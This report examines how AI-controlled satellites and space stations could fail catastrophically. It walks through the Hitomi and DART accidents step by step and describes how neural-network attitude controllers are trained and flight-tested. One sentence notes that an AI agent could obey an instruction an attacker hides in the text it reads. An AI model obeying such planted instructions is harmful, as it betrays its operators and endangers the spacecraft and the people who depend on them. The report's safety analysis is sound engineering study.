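# Catastrophic failure of AI-controlled satellites and space stations, and the safety engineering it calls for

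## What AI controls in space, and what would count as a catastrophe

A satellite is an uncrewed spacecraft that orbits the Earth for purposes such as relaying internet traffic, photographing the ground or broadcasting the time signals that navigation depends on. A space station is a larger spacecraft in which people live. People cannot make every decision in controlling either one, because spacecraft close to the Earth travel at more than seven kilometres per second and many are out of reach of their operators for much of the day. Software on board has therefore always done part of the work. Until recently that software followed fixed rules. Since 2025 research teams have also flown neural networks that steer a satellite, and companies have begun to try language models in satellite operations. This report examines how such control could fail on a large scale and which engineering would limit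 the damage.

### The parts of a space system

Engineers divide a satellite into a bus and a payload. The bus keeps the satellite working. According to Mediasat's *Военные США передали управление спутником искусственному интеллекту* (2026), it handles attitude (the direction in which the spacecraft points), power, communications and temperature control. Many buses also carry thrusters for changing orbit. The payload is the equipment that carries out the mission, such as a camera or a radio relay. The division matters for safety because a payload error usually spoils only the payload's output, as when image-recognition software mistakes a cloud for a ship and produces a false report. An error in attitude control can turn the solar panels away from the Sun and the antenna away from the Earth, and the satellite may then fail permanently even if the payload is undamaged.

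The ground segment consists of the antennas, computers, software and staff that send commands to satellites and receive their data, including telemetry, the satellites' measurements of their own condition. Kumar, Elemasetty and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-powered space systems including launch, space, ground and user segments*, also cover the launch vehicle and the users' equipment, and find applications of AI in all four segments.

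A constellation is a fleet of satellites that one operator runs as a single system. The satellites are usually nearly identical and share the same software, which keeps costs down but also means that a fault in one may be present in all of them. A crewed station has a bus like any other spacecraft, plus life support, which supplies air and water and keeps pressure and temperature steady.

### The orbits and how full they are

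Low Earth orbit reaches up to about 2,000 kilometres and holds most satellites for internet and imaging, as well as the crewed stations. Navigation satellites mostly fly at around 20,000 kilometres, in medium Earth orbit. In geosynchronous orbit, at about 36,000 kilometres, a satellite circles the Earth once a day, so it can stay over the same part of the globe, which suits television and weather satellites.

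Astronomer Jonathan McDowell's *Satellite statistics* (Jonathan's Space Pages, 2026) lists 17,316 active satellites on 26 November 2026, of which 11,177 belonged to SpaceX's Starlink internet constellation. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) counted fewer, about 15,800 functioning satellites at the start of that month, presumably because it applies a different test of what still works. An earlier table on Jonathan's Space Pages, from February 2026, lists roughly 13,700 satellites in low Earth orbit, 268 in medium orbit and 572 in geosynchronous orbit. About 2,500 of those in low orbit are in sun-synchronous orbits, which pass over each place at the same local solar time, so their photographs have comparable light.

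In the lower part of low Earth orbit, up to roughly 600 kilometres, thin air drags dead objects down within years. Jonathan's Space Pages lists 14,770 active satellites there and only 32 catalogued pieces of debris. The upper part has 1,504 active satellites and 9,166 pieces of debris, including almost all the surviving fragments of past collisions. Debris at around 1,000 kilometres can stay up for centuries, so an accident there does far more harm than the same accident at the altitude of most Starlink satellites.

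The number of active satellites grew from 13,005 to 16,819 in the twelve months to about September 2026, with nearly 13 launched per day, according to figures from the French tracking company Look Up published in Báo Mới's *Gần 17.000 vệ tinh hoạt động quanh Trái Đất*. *The ESO is Deeply Concerned About Space Data Centers* (Gough, 2026) reports the approval of Starmind, a SpaceX system of up to one million more satellites for AI computing. They may not all be built, but a fleet of one million would be nearly sixty times the number now active.

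### Three kinds of control that share one name

The word "AI" covers at least three kinds of automatic control in this field, and they fail in different ways.

Rule-based automation acts without a person, following rules that engineers wrote in advance. A simple rule might switch off the payload when the battery falls below a set charge, and a long chain of such rules can manage a whole spacecraft. Starlink is the current large-scale example. Its satellites have manoeuvred around predicted close approaches without direct human input since 2019. Such automation can be very capable. Whitney (2025) points to a system that measures spacecraft trajectories autonomously, using classical estimation and tracking algorithms and no machine learning.

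A neural-network controller turns sensor readings into commands using a large set of adjustable numbers instead of rules written by people. These numbers are usually set by reinforcement learning. The network tries actions in a simulator, a formula scores the results, and the training program adjusts the numbers to make higher-scoring actions more likely. In July 2026, the US Air Force Research Laboratory announced that such a network had controlled the attitude of a small satellite during a single orbit (AFRL, 2026).

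An AI agent is a system, built on a language model, that plans a task and carries it out through software tools. Nield (2026), in *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing*, describes agents aboard the satellite YAM-9 that analyse its images. They work with the payload and do not steer the satellite.

Publicity blurs the distinctions between rules, networks and agents. AFRL calls its attitude network an "AI agent", and the trade magazine of the satellite-technology company Kratos describes Starlink's avoidance manoeuvres as AI. The distinctions matter because these systems fail in different ways. A rule fails when its programmers made a mistake or did not foresee a case, and an engineer can usually find the line of code responsible afterwards. A network can fail because conditions in orbit differ from those in its simulator, and it has no equivalent line to inspect.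 An agent can misunderstand its task, or obey an instruction that an attacker has hidden in the text it reads.

As far as outsiders can tell, rule-based automation runs the large fleets today, though SpaceX does not publish its flight software, which may include a learned component. *Space AI* (Wang, 2025) describes constellations as relying on automated workflows to assess and avoid close approaches. According to Kratos, one reason machine learning has made little progress in that task is that a model would need to be trained on which close approaches would have ended in a collision, and nobody knows this for the many thousands on record.

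Neural-network controllers remain experimental. University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025) claims the first flight of a learned attitude controller, on 30 October 2025. Two years earlier, South China Morning Post's *China scientists carry out ‘rule-breaking’ AI experiment in space* (2023) reported that Chinese researchers gave an AI full control of a satellite for 24 hours. The public record includes AI control only for periods of this length.

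Agents are at an even earlier stage in issuing commands. *AstroAgentBench* (2026) summarises their present work in satellite operations as monitoring telemetry, finding procedures, explaining anomalies and executing commands that a human has confirmed. Some recent research goes further and puts language models inside the control loop itself, according to the survey of the field in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026). By contrast, *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System in the Mega-Constellation Era* (2026) limits its language model to a copilot role, on the principle that responsibility in spaceflight cannot pass to a machine and humans keep absolute authority over control.

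### The case for more autonomy

The most common argument for giving AI more control of spacecraft is fleet size. The Aerospace Corporation's *Aerospace and Google Public Sector Collaborate to Modernize Satellite Anomaly Resolution* (2026) describes engineers who move between separate screens for the bus, the payload and the ground network, and spend critical minutes working out whether an alarm is genuine. One team can do this for a few dozen satellites but not for thousands. In *AI is ready to run spacecraft*, Halliwell (2026) gives the growth of constellations as the main reason to hand over more of the work to AI.

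Signal delay is a much stronger reason for onboard control far from Earth than near it. A radio signal takes between about three and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there must assess the ground ahead by itself. A round trip to geosynchronous orbit takes about a quarter of a second. In low orbit, the main constraint is how briefly a satellite is in contact with the ground. It circles the Earth in about an hour and a half and stays above the horizon of a given antenna for some ten minutes. The first Würzburg test, for example, took place during a pass from 11:40 to 11:49 in the morning. Large operators reduce the problem with many ground stations or links between satellites, but a university with one antenna has to work within these short passes. Mediasat reports that armed forces also worry that an opponent might cut the link or disable the control centre.

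Cost is another reason to give AI control of spacecraft. *GUIDE* (2026), a research paper on language models as spacecraft operators, describes operations as expensive, risky and slow to improve, because a mission cannot reset its environment and try again. *Toward Trainable AI Agents for Satellite Operations* notes that universities and small companies have far fewer staff and tools than large operators, and that a single missed anomaly can end one of their missions. Learned control might also save work before launch. Engineers sometimes spend months or years tuning a conventional attitude controller by hand, according to the University of Würzburg, and training in a simulator automates much of that work.

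This is a good case for automation but a weaker one for learned automation. Starlink grew to more than 11,000 satellites with no public sign that it needed a neural network to steer them. Whitney argues that hand-written methods reach a point where each further advance takes so much manual effort that neural networks become necessary. That may well be right for difficult tasks such as manoeuvring close to another spacecraft, but routine pointing is not obviously that difficult. People who work on the technology are also cautious. Jeffrey Parker of the company Advanced Space told Kratos that a spacecraft should have an AI response only if engineers have fully tested it, and Giuseppe Borghi of ESA said in the same article that trust is still missing because "we don't understand why it is doing this".

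### What counts as a catastrophe

Spacecraft fail fairly often, and most failures hurt only their owners and customers. In autumn 2026 the American company Starfish Space lost Otter 24C, a 335-kilogram satellite that was to inspect defunct objects for NASA, about a month after launch. РБК-Україна's *NASA втратила унікальний супутник* reports that an error in the fault protection of the satellite's bus had switched off the radio completely, so nobody could send the command to switch it on again. Aviation Week's *NASA-Backed Starfish Space Mission Loses Contact With Otter Spacecraft* confirms that the satellite cannot be recovered. The failure is instructive because a safety mechanism caused it. A catastrophe, as the term is used here, requires harm well beyond one spacecraft and its mission, so the loss of Otter 24C does not qualify. Four outcomes do.

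1. Debris damages an orbital region. A single break-up is too low a bar: ESA estimates that more than 660 fragmentation events have occurred since the start of the space age. When the Chinese satellite Yaogan 50-02 broke up at about 960 kilometres in August 2026, it left 42 catalogued pieces, according to Báo Mới, and other operators carried on. The threshold lies where fragments force operators to abandon a band of altitudes, or to accept markedly higher losses there for years.

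2. A service fails on which other infrastructure depends. Starlink alone has over 10 million users in more than 160 countries, by the count of Aliyeva (2026), in *Starlink’s satellite constellation continues to grow*. An hour without internet is a nuisance for most of them. The matter becomes catastrophic when the outage lasts, or when it takes down emergency communications or other systems that have no substitute.

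3. A crew dies. Here scale is beside the point, and one station is enough.

4. A fleet does harm through hostile or unintended use. An intruder might gain the power to command it, or its own software might pursue the wrong target, while every satellite works as built. Any satellite with thrusters is potentially a projectile, and the skill of approaching other objects is spreading: in July 2026 the American company True Anomaly ran a pursuit exercise between two satellites in which, Báo Mới reports, some of the close approaches were automatic.

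One event can produce several of these outcomes. For example, a collision in a busy orbit might end a service and send fragments towards a station.

### Why the evidence is indirect

No public report up to December 2026 attributes any of these four outcomes to a learned system, whether a neural-network controller or an AI agent. The nearest entries in incident collections concern possible harm. For example, OECD's *KAI to Test Autonomous AI Satellite Fault Response in Space* (2026) covers a Korean plan to let an AI respond to faults on a small satellite. It classes the plan as a hazard because the plan could plausibly lead to harm but has not done so.

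This clean record is very weak evidence of safety, because learned controllers have flown on only a handful of satellites for short periods. A controller that failed at random moments, once a month on average, would be intolerable in service, but it would still get through a nine-minute test about 4,799 times out of 4,800. Companies and armed forces may also keep some failures secret.

Evidence on large-scale failure therefore has to come from other sources, each with its own limits. Calculations can estimate how soon satellites would collide if they stopped manoeuvring, but the estimates depend on the assumptions used. Outages of satellite networks have harmed people and show how far one fault can spread, but the faults so far have been in conventional software and equipment. Flight experiments with neural networks test the new technology directly, but under close supervision and on small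 satellites whose loss would harm few people.

The longest record of failures comes from older automation. NASA (2024) lists significant software failures, defined as cases where software or automation behaved unexpectedly and caused death, injury, the loss of a mission or a serious close call. The list includes the loss of the Japanese X-ray telescope Hitomi in 2016 and the unplanned rotation of the International Space Station in 2021. These cases show what happens to a spacecraft when its control software acts on wrong information about the spacecraft's motion, and those effects are the same whether engineers wrote the software or trained it. The cases don't show how often a neural network would err.

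## Hitomi and DART: two failures of automatic control without machine learning

The Japanese X-ray observatory Hitomi spun itself apart in 2016. In 2005 the American test vehicle DART ran into the satellite it was approaching. Both spacecraft followed rules that engineers had written by hand, and both failures began when the software's estimates of the spacecraft's motion were wrong. The investigators published enough detail to follow each failure step by step.

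### The control loop

A spacecraft's automatic control runs in a loop. Sensors measure the craft's motion, and software combines their readings into a state estimate, which is a best guess at where the craft is, which way it points and how fast it is moving or turning. A control law compares the estimate with the target and computes a command. Actuators, such as thrusters or reaction wheels (motor-driven flywheels that turn the spacecraft one way when they speed up the other way), carry out the command. Then the sensors measure again. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes several such loops stacked in layers, from the operator's request at the top down to the speed of a single wheel.

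A simple control law for attitude is

torque = −(k₁ × angle error) − (k₂ × rotation rate),

where k₁ and k₂ are fixed positive numbers. The small satellite InnoCube, which carried the University of Würzburg's neural network, uses a version of this law as its normal controller, as Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) explain in *LeLaR*. The angle error and the rotation rate in the formula are estimates, because the software has no access to the true values. Suppose a satellite is at rest and points exactly where it should, but the estimate puts its rotation at 20 degrees per hour. The law commands a torque against this rotation, and the satellite begins to turn the other way. It settles when the estimated rate reaches zero, and by then it is really turning at 20 degrees per hour. The control law has done exactly what its designers intended.

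Such errors arise easily because each sensor has weaknesses. A gyroscope measures rotation quickly, and software adds up its readings to get an angle, but every gyroscope has a small offset, or bias. An uncorrected bias of 0.01 degrees per second grows into an error of 36 degrees within an hour. A star tracker, a camera that recognises star patterns, gives the attitude directly but more slowly, and it is useless when the Earth blocks its view. Software therefore blends the two, usually with a Kalman filter. In its simplest form the filter computes

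new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction).

K is the gain, and a higher gain moves the estimate further from the prediction and closer to the new measurement. The filter also estimates the gyroscope's bias and subtracts it from the gyroscope's reading, so an error in the bias estimate has the same effect as a false rotation.

### Hitomi: a false rotation becomes a real one

Hitomi was a 2.7-tonne satellite orbiting about 575 kilometres up. It cost $273 million, according to Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?*, and broke up 38 days after its launch on 17 February 2016. The Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency (JAXA) reconstructed the events from telemetry and simulations. Its *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) gives all times in Japanese time and places the decisive events on 26 March.

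At 03:01 Hitomi began a turn towards the active galaxy Markarian 205. The turn was due to end at 03:22, nine minutes after the satellite had passed out of contact with its main ground station. The Earth then blocked the star tracker's view until 04:00. At 04:10 the tracker resumed work and the software reset its Kalman filter. The designers had chosen a high gain for the period after a reset so that the attitude would settle quickly and leave more time for observation, but this also made the estimated gyroscope bias jump briefly. After earlier turns, steady star-tracker readings had brought the estimate back down. This time the tracker lost its lock again almost at once, probably because its factory settings left it too few bright stars, and the estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees per hour.

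By 04:14 the star tracker was working again, but the software ignored any reading that differed from its own estimate by more than one degree, because the designers expected such differences to come from noise. The false rotation of 21.7 degrees per hour opened a gap that large in less than three minutes, after which the software rejected the only readings that could have corrected its estimate.

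The reaction wheels, countering a rotation that was not happening, turned the spacecraft at about 22 degrees per hour, which is slower than the hour hand of a clock. Over several hours, this turned the solar panels away from the Sun. By the last contact, the side that should have stayed within 30 degrees of the Sun's direction was about 123 degrees away from it.

Hitomi carried sun sensors that could have revealed this, but its fault protection did not use them. They measured accurately only within 20 degrees, while observations could require a tilt of up to 30. The project team feared needless switches to safe mode, a minimal state in which a spacecraft secures power and communication and waits for its operators, because each switch would have reduced observing time. The software therefore calculated the Sun's direction from its own attitude estimate, which indicated that the panels were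 facing the Sun.

People on the ground could also have noticed the problem. Overseas stations picked up Hitomi at 05:49, 07:31 and 09:52, and the telemetry showed a wrong attitude and abnormal temperatures. But since 17 March JAXA had used these stations only to check the orbit, not to monitor telemetry. The designers had considered an automatic alarm for when a star tracker's readings go unused, but had left operators to watch for this instead. JAXA found that the operators had not received adequate instructions for doing so.

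Meanwhile, angular momentum was building up in the wheels. Outside forces such as the uneven pull of gravity constantly twist a large satellite, and the wheels absorb the twist by changing speed. Hitomi used magnetic torquers, electromagnets that push against the Earth's magnetic field, to slow the wheels down again, a process called unloading. The right current depends on the satellite's orientation in the field, so unloading failed because the attitude estimate was wrong. At the last contact, which ended at 10:04, the wheels held 112 newton-metre-seconds of angular momentum, against a limit of 120.

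No telemetry exists for what followed. In JAXA's reconstruction, the wheels reached their limit between 10:06 and 10:10, and the fault protection switched to a safe mode that steers with thrusters. This mode changes to a backup gyroscope and computer and looks for the Sun with the sun sensors, so it would probably have recovered from the false estimate and saved the satellite if the table the software used to choose which thrusters to fire had been correct. That table had been wrong since 28 February.

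On that day Hitomi had extended a long boom with X-ray detectors. This changed the satellite's balance, so operators uploaded new thruster parameters to match. A support company had prepared the parameters three days earlier, on a busy day and outside the written operations plan. Its operator, who was doing this job for the first time and without a manual, had to copy 24 numbers from one software tool into another that accepted only positive values. Six of the numbers had minus signs, and the operator left them in. The company had a simulator that could have exposed the mistake. One employee orally asked another to run it, but did not make clear that the new parameters needed checking, and nobody verified them. JAXA ordered the upload without confirming that this had been done.

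A simplified example from JAXA shows the effect of the wrong signs. To turn the satellite in the negative direction about one axis, thrusters 2 and 4 should each fire for 100 units of time. With the wrong signs, the software calculated −100 for those two and zero for thrusters 1 and 3. A fuel-saving step then subtracted the smallest value from all four. That left 100 for thrusters 1 and 3 and zero for thrusters 2 and 4, which turns the satellite in the positive direction. As a result, the thrusters sped up a positive rotation whenever the controller was supposed to slow it.

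From a structural analysis, JAXA calculated that the boom would break at a spin of about 125 degrees per second around the relevant axis, and the solar panels at about 150. The agency traced 11 fragments back to a common position and estimated that the break-up happened at 10:37. The US military estimated 10:42, give or take 11 minutes. JAXA stopped trying to recover the satellite on 28 April, and Japan later built a replacement, XRISM (*Soft X-ray Imager of the Xtend system onboard XRISM*, 2025).

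### DART: a collision at walking pace

DART, short for Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology, was a 362-kilogram vehicle that NASA launched on 15 April 2005. It was meant to find the military communications satellite MUBLCOM and manoeuvre around it for a day without human help. The main public source is NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, a ten-page summary. NASA withheld the full report, citing export controls, but NASA Watch later noticed a much longer version online.

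DART had no means of receiving commands from the ground, which its designers considered appropriate for a demonstration of autonomy. Controllers saw irregularities in navigation during the approach. When DART left its last waiting orbit, about 40 kilometres behind the target, they saw that it was using far too much propellant. They had up to three hours before the collision but could not intervene.

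The excess came from repeated resets in the navigation software. DART estimated its position and speed and compared them with GPS measurements. If the two differed too much, the software discarded its estimate and restarted from the GPS readings. But the velocity from the main GPS receiver was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second, so each restart began with a false speed. The estimate then drifted away from the measurements, and after about three minutes the software reset itself again. The thrusters fired after each drift to correct errors that were partly imaginary.

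Several earlier decisions made this possible. The team knew of the receiver's fault but never installed the fix, because most of the team believed the software did not use the velocity reading. The simulator modeled the velocity measurement as perfect, so tests before launch could not reveal the problem. Shortly before launch, engineers lowered the filter's gain and, under schedule pressure, did not test the change properly. With the lower gain, the filter gave too little weight to new measurements for its estimate to recover after a reset. When investigators repeated the analysis with the original gain, the cycle of resets stopped. Hitomi's gain was high and DART's was low, so no general rule about gains would have protected both, and each value needed a test with realistic sensor errors.

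For the final approach, DART was to switch from GPS to a laser-based sensor that could measure the distance to the target. The software allowed the full switch only if the vehicle passed through an imaginary sphere with a radius of 6.3 metres, 200 metres behind MUBLCOM. DART missed the sphere by less than two metres. From then on, the laser sensor gave the direction to the target with growing accuracy, but the distance still came from the faulty navigation, so DART could not judge how close it was.

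DART had a collision-avoidance function, which became active 83 seconds before impact but used the same navigation data as the rest of the software. At the moment of collision, these data showed MUBLCOM 130 metres away and DART retreating at 0.3 metres per second, when DART was actually moving towards the satellite at 1.5 metres per second. Both craft survived because their relative speed was so low, whereas objects on crossing orbits can meet at several kilometres per second.

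Three minutes and 49 seconds later, DART's software wrongly calculated that the propellant had reached its lower limit and began the planned departure. About 30 per cent of the propellant remained in the tank. NASA had spent $110 million on the mission, which met none of the 14 requirements for close-range operations.

### Where each chain could have been broken

Scott Croomes, the chief investigator of the DART accident, explained in Malik (2006), *A Wealth of Errors Led to DART Spacecraft’s Failure, Chief Investigator Says*, that several faults had to come together and that removing any one of them would have prevented the accident. Hitomi's record supports the same conclusion about its own failure. The table lists an engineering measure for each link in the two chains of events. Most of these measures appear in the two agencies' findings, but the momentum alarm, the spin cut-off, the propellant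 limit and the automatic retreat are inferences from the events.

| Link | Measure that would have broken it |
|---|---|
| **Hitomi:** bias estimate stays high when the star tracker drops out | Lower gain after a reset, or the second star tracker as an active backup |
| Software rejects correct star-tracker readings for hours | Time limit on ignoring a sensor |
| Solar panels turn away from the Sun without an alarm | Switch to safe mode based on sun sensors or measured power |
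| Three ground contacts pass without a reaction | Telemetry checks after each turn while the star tracker is still on trial |
| Wheels approach their momentum limit | Alarm well below the limit |
| Thrusters accelerate the spin | Simulator run before any upload; cut-off that stops the thrusters if braking increases the spin |
| **DART:** resets bring in a false velocity | The known software fix; a simulator that includes the receiver's real error |
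| Low gain prevents recovery | Test of the late change on flight hardware and software |
| Thrusters waste propellant | Propellant limit for each phase, with a retreat when the craft exceeds it |
| Missed sphere blocks the switch to distance measurement | Larger switching zone; automatic retreat if the switch fails |
| Collision avoidance uses the same false data | Separate collision monitor with its own sensor |

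Each phase of the mission needs its own propellant limit. DART had only a lower limit for the whole tank, which took effect after the collision. A limit for each phase would have taken effect sooner, because the excess propellant use was visible from the start of the close approach.

If the sun sensors had triggered safe mode early, JAXA expects that Hitomi would have entered a version of safe mode controlled by its wheels. That would have reset the bias estimate and left the thrusters off, so the wrong parameters would have done no harm that day. But they would have remained in the software as a danger in the next emergency, and only a simulator run could have removed that danger.

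Independent sensors are the most important measure in the table. In both spacecraft, the protective function relied on the same estimate whose failure it should have detected. After the accidents, JAXA told its other projects to judge attitude by direct measurements, such as sun-sensor output or generated power, when star-tracker data are unavailable. NASA recommended that future rendezvous craft carry collision sensing that is completely independent of their main navigation sensors.

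Such checks can interfere with a mission. A narrow sun sensor would have needlessly interrupted some of Hitomi's observations, and retreating at every irregularity might have ended DART's mission without a single useful test. The designers knew about these drawbacks and had much less reason to think about the rare failure. JAXA found that Hitomi's design documents contained detailed requirements for good observing conditions but very few for safety.

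### What carries over to learned controllers

A neural-network controller usually replaces only the control law, so faults in the sensors, the state estimate and the actuators remain. In the Würzburg experiment, the network received an attitude that software had calculated by adding up gyroscope readings, with no star tracker to correct them. Djebko and colleagues chose this because they wanted to test control, not navigation. A false bias of 21.7 degrees per hour would have given the network a wrong attitude, as it did Hitomi's control law. The error would have reached about five degrees in the 15-minute experiment and would have kept growing in permanent service.

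The false input would not look unusual, so it would not trigger software that can sometimes warn when a network receives inputs unlike those in its training. Once the wheels have turned a satellite at the false rate, the estimated rotation is zero and the estimated attitude is on target, which is as ordinary as any input an attitude controller receives.

Training could help to some extent. Djebko and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which a learned controller turned a satellite's solar panels towards the Sun after failures for which it had no explicit fault model. Their own network also receives wheel speeds and magnetic-field readings, which give some independent evidence of the satellite's motion. It might learn to use this evidence if its training included false gyroscope data, but this would need to be tested. Hobbs and colleagues, who took another learned attitude controller from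 simulation to orbit, mention deliberate sensor faults as a possible addition to their hardware tests but had not yet tried them. These tests should probably include sensors that are slightly wrong, because DART's designers had analysed the complete failure of navigation components but not their partial failure.

Upload errors can also happen with a neural network controller, because ordinary code still surrounds the network. Hobbs and colleagues found a mistake in the calculation of attitude commands only when they ran their software on the flight processor with a simulated spacecraft. Somebody who knew the required format could have spotted the six minus signs in Hitomi's table by reading it, but engineers can't check a network's parameters this way. The networks that Hobbs and colleagues describe as typical have two to six layers of 32 to 512 nodes. With the 39 inputs and three outputs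 of the Würzburg controller, such a network would contain between about 2,400 and 1.3 million numbers, and reading any one of them wouldn't reveal whether its sign was wrong. A checksum can prove that the file arrived intact, but engineers have to run the network to find out whether it behaves correctly.

Engineers can also use a written rule to predict what a system will do in cases nobody has tested. Hitomi's one-degree rule, for example, tells them that any larger gap will make the system reject the star tracker's data, whatever caused the gap. Tests of a neural network show only how it behaves in the cases tested. Mathematical proofs could cover more cases, but according to Hobbs and colleagues, they still work only for small sets of possible states and short periods.

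However, readable rules did not prevent either failure. Reviewers of Hitomi's design had discussed the jump in the bias estimate before launch and decided against a change, and DART's fault had a known fix. The readable rules helped much more after the accidents, when investigators traced the damage to particular rules and numbers. Investigators could still do part of this work with a network. A trained network normally stays fixed in flight and gives the same output for the same input, so they could replay recorded data and reproduce a bad command. But they would have no faulty line to correct, so they would have to retrain the network, which could change its behaviour in other situations.

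Simulator errors are more dangerous when the simulator is also used to train the controller. DART's simulator hid a fault in software that people had written separately. A learned controller gets its behaviour from the simulator, so one mistaken assumption can both cause a fault and hide it in testing. After DART, NASA recommended that engineers check their simulators as rigorously as the flight software, which is therefore even more important for neural networks.

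Both accidents began with a wrong state estimate, and learned software may take over state estimation too, for example by working out a spacecraft's position from camera images. Hobbs and colleagues restrict their test framework to learned decisions and leave learned perception to future work. An independent check would be useful there because it doesn't require anyone to understand how the software reached its estimate. If a satellite is in sunlight and its solar panels produce almost no power, something is wrong, whatever attitude the software has calculated.

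## Neural networks that steer satellites: training, testing and failure

A simple attitude control law has two fixed numbers, k₁ and k₂, which an engineer chooses. A neural-network controller has thousands of such numbers, which a training program sets by trial and error in a simulator. One German and one American team have published detailed accounts of satellites that flew under such a controller.

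### How a network learns to point a satellite

Before training, engineers have to define the observation (the numbers the network receives at each step), the actions it can take in response, and the reward, which scores the result. In *Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Whitney and Melville (2025) describe a simple example they built for a 3U CubeSat, a satellite about the size of three ten-centimetre cubes in a row. Their network receives the satellite's attitude, rotation, position, velocity, battery charge and wheel speeds. It can let the satellite drift, turn the solar panels towards the Sun, or unload the reaction wheels with thrusters. The reward is the share of simulated time the satellite keeps working, so surviving for six months gives a score close to 1. An unrecoverable failure, chiefly an empty battery or saturated wheels, ends the run with a score below −1.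 On the real satellite, the network made predictions from live data but had no authority to issue commands.

The University of Würzburg's network works at a lower level, setting a torque for each of the satellite's three wheels. As Djebko and colleagues describe it, the network receives 39 numbers once a second. These include the attitude error, the rotation rate, the wheel speeds and the magnetic field, mostly for both the current second and the previous one, to show how the satellite is moving. Before penalties, a step earns up to 1 point while the attitude error shrinks and loses between 1 and 2 points when the satellite drifts away from its target. Once the satellite is within about one degree of the target and almost still, a step can earn about 21 points.

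Most of these projects use a training method called proximal policy optimization. During training, the network chooses its actions partly at random, and a second network estimates how much reward to expect from each situation. The difference between the actual and the expected result is the advantage, A. The training program then adjusts the first network to increase the average of

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ) × A),

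where ρ is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and "clip" keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2 in the Würzburg settings. An action that turned out better than expected becomes more likely, but the program gains nothing by raising its probability more than 20 per cent in one round. This prevents a few lucky trials from overturning everything learned so far. The last round of the Würzburg training ran for a billion one-second steps, or nearly 32 years of simulated flight.

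After training, engineers discard the second network, freeze the numbers in the first and upload them to the satellite, so the controller does not learn in orbit.

### Repeatable but hard to predict

Each unit, or neuron, in such a network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The Würzburg wheel controller has three layers of 64 neurons and about 11,000 numbers in total. *Optimality Principles in Spacecraft Neural Guidance and Control* (2023) describes guidance networks with three layers of 120 neurons. These networks are tiny compared with language models, which have billions of numbers, and InnoCube's 40-megahertz microcontroller needs only 38 milliseconds to calculate a command.

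A frozen network always gives the same output for the same input, but engineers can't tell from its 11,000 numbers how it will respond to an input they haven't tried. They also can't test every case, because ten values for each of 39 inputs would give 10³⁹ combinations.

Whitney and Melville therefore sample their network and draw maps of its behaviour. One map might show battery charge on one axis and wheel speed on the other, with a colour for the chosen action at each point. An operator can then check that a low battery leads to charging. But each map covers only two inputs, with the others fixed at typical values, so a dangerous combination may not appear on any of them.

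### The Würzburg flight

InnoCube weighs 4.2 kilograms and orbits at about 520 kilometres. In its first test under the network's control, on 30 October 2025, it came within one degree of its target on all three axes after 114 seconds and stayed there for the remaining four and a half minutes of the recording. Djebko and colleagues then retrained the network for stricter safety limits and flew the final version in December. The satellite made seven turns in one session, six of them the same 120-degree turn, and six different turns in another, and it came within one degree of its target every time.

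InnoCube's conventional controller reached that band in only three of the seven turns and two of the six. This is weak evidence about networks in general, because nobody had tuned the conventional controller for precision, since the satellite's original tasks tolerated errors of 17 degrees or more. Also, no second sensor checked the gyroscope's attitude readings.

### The American flight

The network in the test that AFRL announced in July 2026 had a different job, which was to keep a sensor pointed in a set direction while the Sun moved across the scene. It flew on a 6U CubeSat, twice the size of InnoCube. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it had to keep the sensor pointed within 30 degrees of the target direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun.

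The network issued pointing waypoints (attitudes for the satellite to turn to), and conventional software converted these into wheel commands. It did not command thrusters. A bad waypoint can point the satellite in the wrong direction, but conventional software still drives the wheels. The Würzburg network controls the wheels directly, so its errors could spin the satellite within seconds. Neither network could change an orbit, so neither could have caused a collision.

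The American satellite stayed within the Sun limit throughout the test, but from about 1,250 seconds it failed the pointing requirement because it was turning away from the approaching Sun. The two requirements conflict whenever the Sun is within 15 degrees of the target direction, because a sensor pointing within 30 degrees of the target is then less than 45 degrees from the Sun. If the Sun was that close, no controller could have met both requirements, and giving up the target was the right choice. Otherwise, the network turned the satellite further from the Sun than it needed to.

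Hobbs and colleagues compared the flight with their ground tests and found that the simulated attitude was usually within five degrees of the real one. The largest differences came as the satellite settled after big turns. The match is good evidence that the simulator represents this satellite's motion properly, but they made the comparisons after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions, and the network was in control for only part of one orbit. AFRL also had a watchdog and guardrails on board, but only in shadow mode, recording how they would have reacted.

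### When orbit differs from the simulator

InnoCube's real reaction wheels behaved worse than the simulated ones, in ways the training had not included. A wheel could fail to respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after being switched on, and each wheel had a different random delay. Near zero speed, the wheels sometimes failed to respond, and the speed readings could jump by more than 150 revolutions per minute.

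In orbit, the network completed the 120-degree turn with about the same final accuracy as in simulation, but it took 44 to 96 seconds instead of 36 to 38, nearly twice as long on average. The slower turns did no harm on InnoCube, but in a task with a deadline, such as turning a camera away before the Sun enters its view, engineers relying on the simulation would have underestimated the time needed.

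The way a neural network is trained can greatly affect how well it steers. In *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025) trained networks to fly Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres wide that uses fans to move through the cabin of the International Space Station. One network practised on varied targets from the start. Another, with the same design and reward formula, began with an easy target and progressed through 22 levels of increasing difficulty. A target counted as reached if the robot came within ten centimetres and 20 degrees of it. In the simulator used for training, the first network reached fewer than 10 per cent of its targets and the second about 92 per cent. Only the second flew on the station, where it stopped short of its half-metre target when undocking but stayed within the permitted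 error.

Neural networks also tend to do well on inputs that fall between their training examples and badly on inputs beyond them. Engineers usually address this by randomly varying the simulator so that the real satellite falls within the range covered in training. Djebko and colleagues changed the simulated satellite's resistance to rotation by up to 15 per cent on each axis. They also measured their sensors' noise in a vacuum chamber and added slightly more noise than they measured to the simulation. El Hariry, Cini and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Satellite Attitude Control*, went further and trained networks on a simulated satellite in which one randomly chosen wheel had failed.

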